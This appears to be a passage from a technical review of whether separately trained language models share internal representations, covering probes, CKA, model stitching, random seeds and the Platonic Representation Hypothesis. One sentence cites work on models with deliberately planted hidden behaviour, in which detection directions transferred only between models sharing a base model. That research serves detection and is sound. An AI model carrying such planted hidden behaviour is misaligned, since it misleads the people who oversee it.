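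The invented example of nouns and verbs from the introduction to probes shows the effect. Let $A$ replace the first coordinate with the sum of the two and leave the second alone:

| Word | First model | Second model | Weights (1, −1) on second model | Weights (1, −2) on second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 1, verb | −1, noun |
| table | (4, 6) | (10, 6) | 4, verb | −2, noun |
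| eat | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 3, verb | 2, verb |
| sing | (6, 5) | (11, 5) | 6, verb | 1, verb |

The first model's probe weights, (1, −1), label every word in the second model a verb. A probe with the weights (1, −2) labels all four words correctly and gives the same sums as in the first model.

The network's behaviour needn't change either. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if we multiply one layer's output by a matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the next layer computes exactly what it did before. They add that such changes do affect training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the states vary most. Real models may therefore differ less than the proof allows, but probe accuracy doesn't measure how much they differ.

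A penalty on large weights removes the exact equality. In the example, the squared weights add up to 2 for the first model and 5 for the second, so ridge regression would penalise the second probe more and might produce a worse one. If $A$ only rotates the states, the weights keep their length, so the penalty stays the same. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) note that rotating or shifting the states doesn't affect the accuracy of a decoder with an offset and this kind of penalty. Li and Subramani's linear probe has such a penalty, so equal scores on it make extreme stretching less likely, but the directions in the two models could still be entirely different.

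Equal probing accuracy doesn't even show that a linear map exists between the two models' representations. A probe needs only a few directions to tell eight inflections apart, and the models could represent everything else differently.

CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same texts, uses more of the states than probing does, but the two methods are closely related. Harvey and colleagues proved that linear CKA equals the average agreement, suitably scaled, between the best penalised linear readouts of two models over random tasks. A high score means linear readouts of the two models would give similar answers. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, stresses that nobody intended such measures to show that two systems have the same mechanism.

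*All or None* (2024) proves that two next-token predictors have linearly related representations if they assign exactly the same probabilities and their representations have the same width and are diverse enough. Separately trained models never agree exactly, so the theorem gives at most a reason to look for approximate linear maps. It also covers only the representations that directly produce the predictions, not the middle layers, where probes tend to do best on syntax.

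### Other reasons for the curves to match

Several explanations would produce matching curves without any shared organisation in what the models learned. Each predicts a different result on a control experiment:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone gives the answer | Probe layer 0 | The score is already high there |
| The probe learns the task itself | Train it on random control labels | It does almost as well on them |
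| Any transformer would show the curve | Probe a copy with random weights | The untrained copy has a similar curve |
| The models learned from the same text | Probe models trained on different text | Their curves differ |
| The models share a design | Probe models with a different design | Their curves differ |

For inflection, the high scores at layer 0 are consistent with the first explanation, but the selectivity in the middle layers counts against the second. Every model needs both checks, because agreement among 19 curves adds no evidence if they are all high for the same uninteresting reason.

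Comparison with untrained models matters even more for measures such as CKA. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, and found them less alike than untrained models on two measures. Average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Trained models also agreed less on which problems are nearest neighbours (0.435 against 0.592). Untrained transformers process the same text with the same kind of attention and add the results to the same kind of running total, which is apparently enough for them to arrange the problems similarly.

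The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. In another comparison in the same paper, trained models average between 0.83 and 0.90, so the choice of layers or problems must matter a great deal. CKA also tends to be too high when the states have more coordinates than there are problems, as they did here. Still, a similarity of 0.8 between two trained language models means little until someone has measured the untrained ones.

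Shared training text and shared design are harder to rule out as explanations for agreement, because nobody can retrain the released models on different text. Most of them were trained on overlapping collections of web pages. Some were also trained on other models' output. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used preferred answers written by a Qwen3 model. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. If language models behave the same way, agreement in later layers would depend more on shared data than agreement in early layers would.

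The models also share the text used to test them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the trained model and its input, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. Two models given the same 1,000 sentences will both separate long sentences from short ones, and that alone produces some agreement.

### How many models are 19 models?

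Li and Subramani's 19 English models come from only nine families: four versions of Qwen2.5, three of GPT-2, two each of BERT, Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and one each of DeBERTa and Goldfish. A base model and its post-trained version share almost all of their training, so the post-trained model's curve adds little evidence beyond the base model's.

A standard formula puts a rough number on this. Suppose that $m$ models in one family have results with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of these results have a correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

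$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big(1 + \rho\,(m-1)\big)$$

For independent models it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The family is therefore worth

$$\frac{m}{1 + \rho\,(m-1)}$$

independent models. As an illustration, take a correlation of 0.9 within each family. Nobody has measured this value.

| Models in family | Number of families | Worth per family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.05 | 5.26 |
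| 3 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The 19 models are then worth about 9.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth 11.8.

Both totals assume that the families are independent, which is optimistic given how much training text and design they share. If we kept one model per family and the nine results had a correlation of 0.5, the same formula would make them equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent results. Adding another Qwen model would hardly help, and adding a model with a different design, trained on different text, would help far more.

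Comparing models in pairs can make the problem harder to see. Usama and Chang's 14 models form 91 pairs, but each model appears in 13 of them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports twelve comparisons from only three models, six ordered pairs for each of two concepts, and warns that the comparisons aren't independent.

### Translating one model's states into another's

If two models represent the same content in different coordinates, researchers should be able to translate between them. They can fit a linear map from one model's states to the other's on ordinary text, then test whether a probe trained on the first model works on the second. Success would be much stronger evidence of shared content than similar probe accuracies on the two models, because the probe is trained without labelled examples from the second.

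Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this on three pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from one family. They trained one map in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged the two to undo each other. They then ran the lower layers of one model, translated the states and let the other model finish. The table gives the error in predicting the next token, where lower is better:

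| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller below, larger above | Larger below, smaller above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to normal performance and as support for "weak universality", the view that models trained on the same data share many features. One GPT-2 hybrid nearly matches the smaller model. The others do clearly worse than both of the models they combine, so a linear map carries over much, but not all, of what the upper layers need.

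Single directions transferred between models better than whole states did. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to the larger one's translated states was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Vectors that made Gemma 2 2B answer in another language transferred well to the 9B model for some languages and poorly for others. The two models in each of the three pairs share a developer and training data, so these results don't show that unrelated models are alike.

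*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* goes further by translating between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all from different developers. The researchers fitted each map on 12,800 neutral texts, without labels for the concepts they wanted to transfer. A probe with weights $w_A$ on model A becomes a probe with weights $M^\top w_A$ on model B, where $M$ is the map from B's states to A's. The proof above uses the same rule but assumes the map is exact, whereas this one is fitted.

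The translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the part of the AUC above chance (0.5) that the target model's own probes achieved. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, a translated probe that keeps 85% of the part above 0.5 has an AUC of 0.90. On the $d'$ scale, which doesn't compress differences near the maximum, the translated probes kept 65% to 79%. Translated steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, usually a smaller share than the probes kept. The models were therefore more similar in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, although errors in the maps may explain part of the difference.

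The maps explained only 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's states on new neutral text, and 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. A map can evidently miss much of a state and still preserve a useful direction, but its accuracy depends on the text used to fit it. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) found a similar limit in linear maps between models' input vectors. These maps connect models only within the subspaces their training used.

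A direction found in one model can fail in another without a good translation between the two. Tsatsos cites 2024 work on models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour, in which a direction that detected the behaviour worked across models built on the same base model but not across models built on different ones.

These experiments are the best available evidence for claim 3, and they support a limited version of it, in which separately trained models can encode some concepts along directions that correspond under a linear map. A comparable test for grammar would be to train a part-of-speech or structural probe on Llama, translate it to Qwen with a map fitted on unlabelled text, and compare it with Qwen's own probe. The test would also need a map from an untrained model as a control, since word identity alone might account for much of the result.

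### The same recipe with different random seeds

Training the same model design several times with different random seeds shows how much models agree when they differ only by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten such runs for each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data.

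The study probed each run for seven properties, including parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. The scores and their development during training were very similar across seeds. Most scores rose quickly between about step 1,000 and step 10,000, then levelled off. The probes combined all layers, so the study doesn't show whether the runs would agree on layer profiles.

The runs agreed less in their answers than in their probe scores. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Such small models often guess, which would lower κ. Still, these runs often give different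 answers despite sharing a design, a recipe and a source of text and having nearly the same probe scores.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probability distributions of models trained from different seeds. During training, the models first become more alike, then less alike, and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smallest never reconverge. Agreement is more reliable for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and content words. This gives some reason to expect grammar to be more stable across seeds than vocabulary, though the study compared predictions, not internal states.

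A model's internal structure can also be stable across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured the CKA between every pair of layers within one model, then compared the pattern across three seeds and found a correlation of about 0.995. Each CKA measurement stays within one model, so it doesn't matter that the seeds have different coordinates. The result suggests that states change from layer to layer in a reproducible way. However, neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones in almost any deep network, so an untrained model might show much of the same pattern.

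### Are models converging on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest argument for a shared organisation. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

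Their main evidence compares language models with vision models on 1,024 pictures and captions. For each pair, they find the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and count how many belong to the same pairs. With $n$ pairs and $k$ neighbours, the score is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\,\big|$$

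where $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of pair $i$. Better language models had higher scores. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were also more alike.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world, in which a model learns to tell observations that occur together from ones that don't. Its vectors then satisfy

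$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. If every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both models arrive at the same arrangement. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge this. They also mention that researchers' shared habits and hardware could produce similar models. Their highest score between language and vision was 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak.

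Other researchers accept that models' representations converge. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of 58 models, reports that they converge towards language. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains why a sentence and its translation have similar representations in a multilingual model. It treats languages as sharing higher-level rules for building sentences but having different lower-level rules. On this account, agreement comes from structure in the data. That is compatible with convergence, but also with the less interesting explanation that the models learned from similar text.

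Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two sources of inflated scores. Even for unrelated states, CKA is above zero by an amount that grows with the number of coordinates per test example. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, repeated the whole analysis many times, and took the level $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. The corrected score is

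$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. A raw CKA of 0.5 with a $\tau$ of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models agree on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

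Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement on neighbours. In a set of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. The agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours considered grew in proportion to the set. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that agreement rises with stronger language models but levels off for recent ones.

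Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strength. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Comparing the same number of neighbours in a larger set also tests finer distinctions, which accounts for at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. They also show that correcting a maximum over many layers can itself remove a trend like the one that vanished in CKA. When they used a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, CKA still increased with the size of the language model. They therefore consider convergence of the overall arrangement an open question.

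Usama and Chang reach the most sceptical conclusion about language models alone, inferring that models share a way of processing input but not a way of reasoning. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 below that layer and 0.274 above it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the reverse was true.

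The drop in the upper layers is large and appeared in almost every pair, so it is hard to dismiss. The evidence that models don't use the shared information is weaker. A probe for whether the answer was correct transferred between models with 66% accuracy, only 3 points better than always guessing the more common label. Removing the relevant directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. But a model could represent how likely it is to be right without needing that information to choose an answer, so a small effect is unsurprising.

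*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that applies to both camps. Similar structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing, because what a state represents also depends on its role in the whole system. Interventions such as those on grammatical number provide evidence about that role, but measures of similarity do not.

The dispute matters less for language models and grammar than it might seem. Two models trained on overlapping text are much more likely to agree than a language model and a vision model, but their shared data is also the obvious explanation for that agreement. The neighbour scores mostly reflect which topics belong together, and nobody in this debate has shown that they track syntax.

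### Models outside the sample

Most of the tests use dense open-weight models with up to about 14 billion parameters. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole network, whereas in many of the largest models each token passes through only part of it. The largest model has 8 billion parameters in Li and Subramani's study and 14 billion in the syntax study by Lu and colleagues. Tsatsos tested models with up to 32 billion, and Usama and Chang repeated part of their analysis on two models with about 70 billion. The main exception is Acevedo and colleagues' comparison of syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

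The strongest current systems are missing from these comparisons because their developers don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't record their internal states. Some results hold across a wide range of model sizes, which makes them less likely to fail suddenly at the next size up. But the missing models also differ in design, data and post-training.

A pattern found in some models can fail in a newer one, even a small one. Lu and colleagues used a probe to identify who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave." On the base version of Qwen3 0.6B, its accuracy averaged 92% over three training runs. On Gemma 4 E4B, which is larger and more recent, it averaged 57% for the base version and 66% for the assistant version, where guessing gives 50%. The test is small, but the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance alone.
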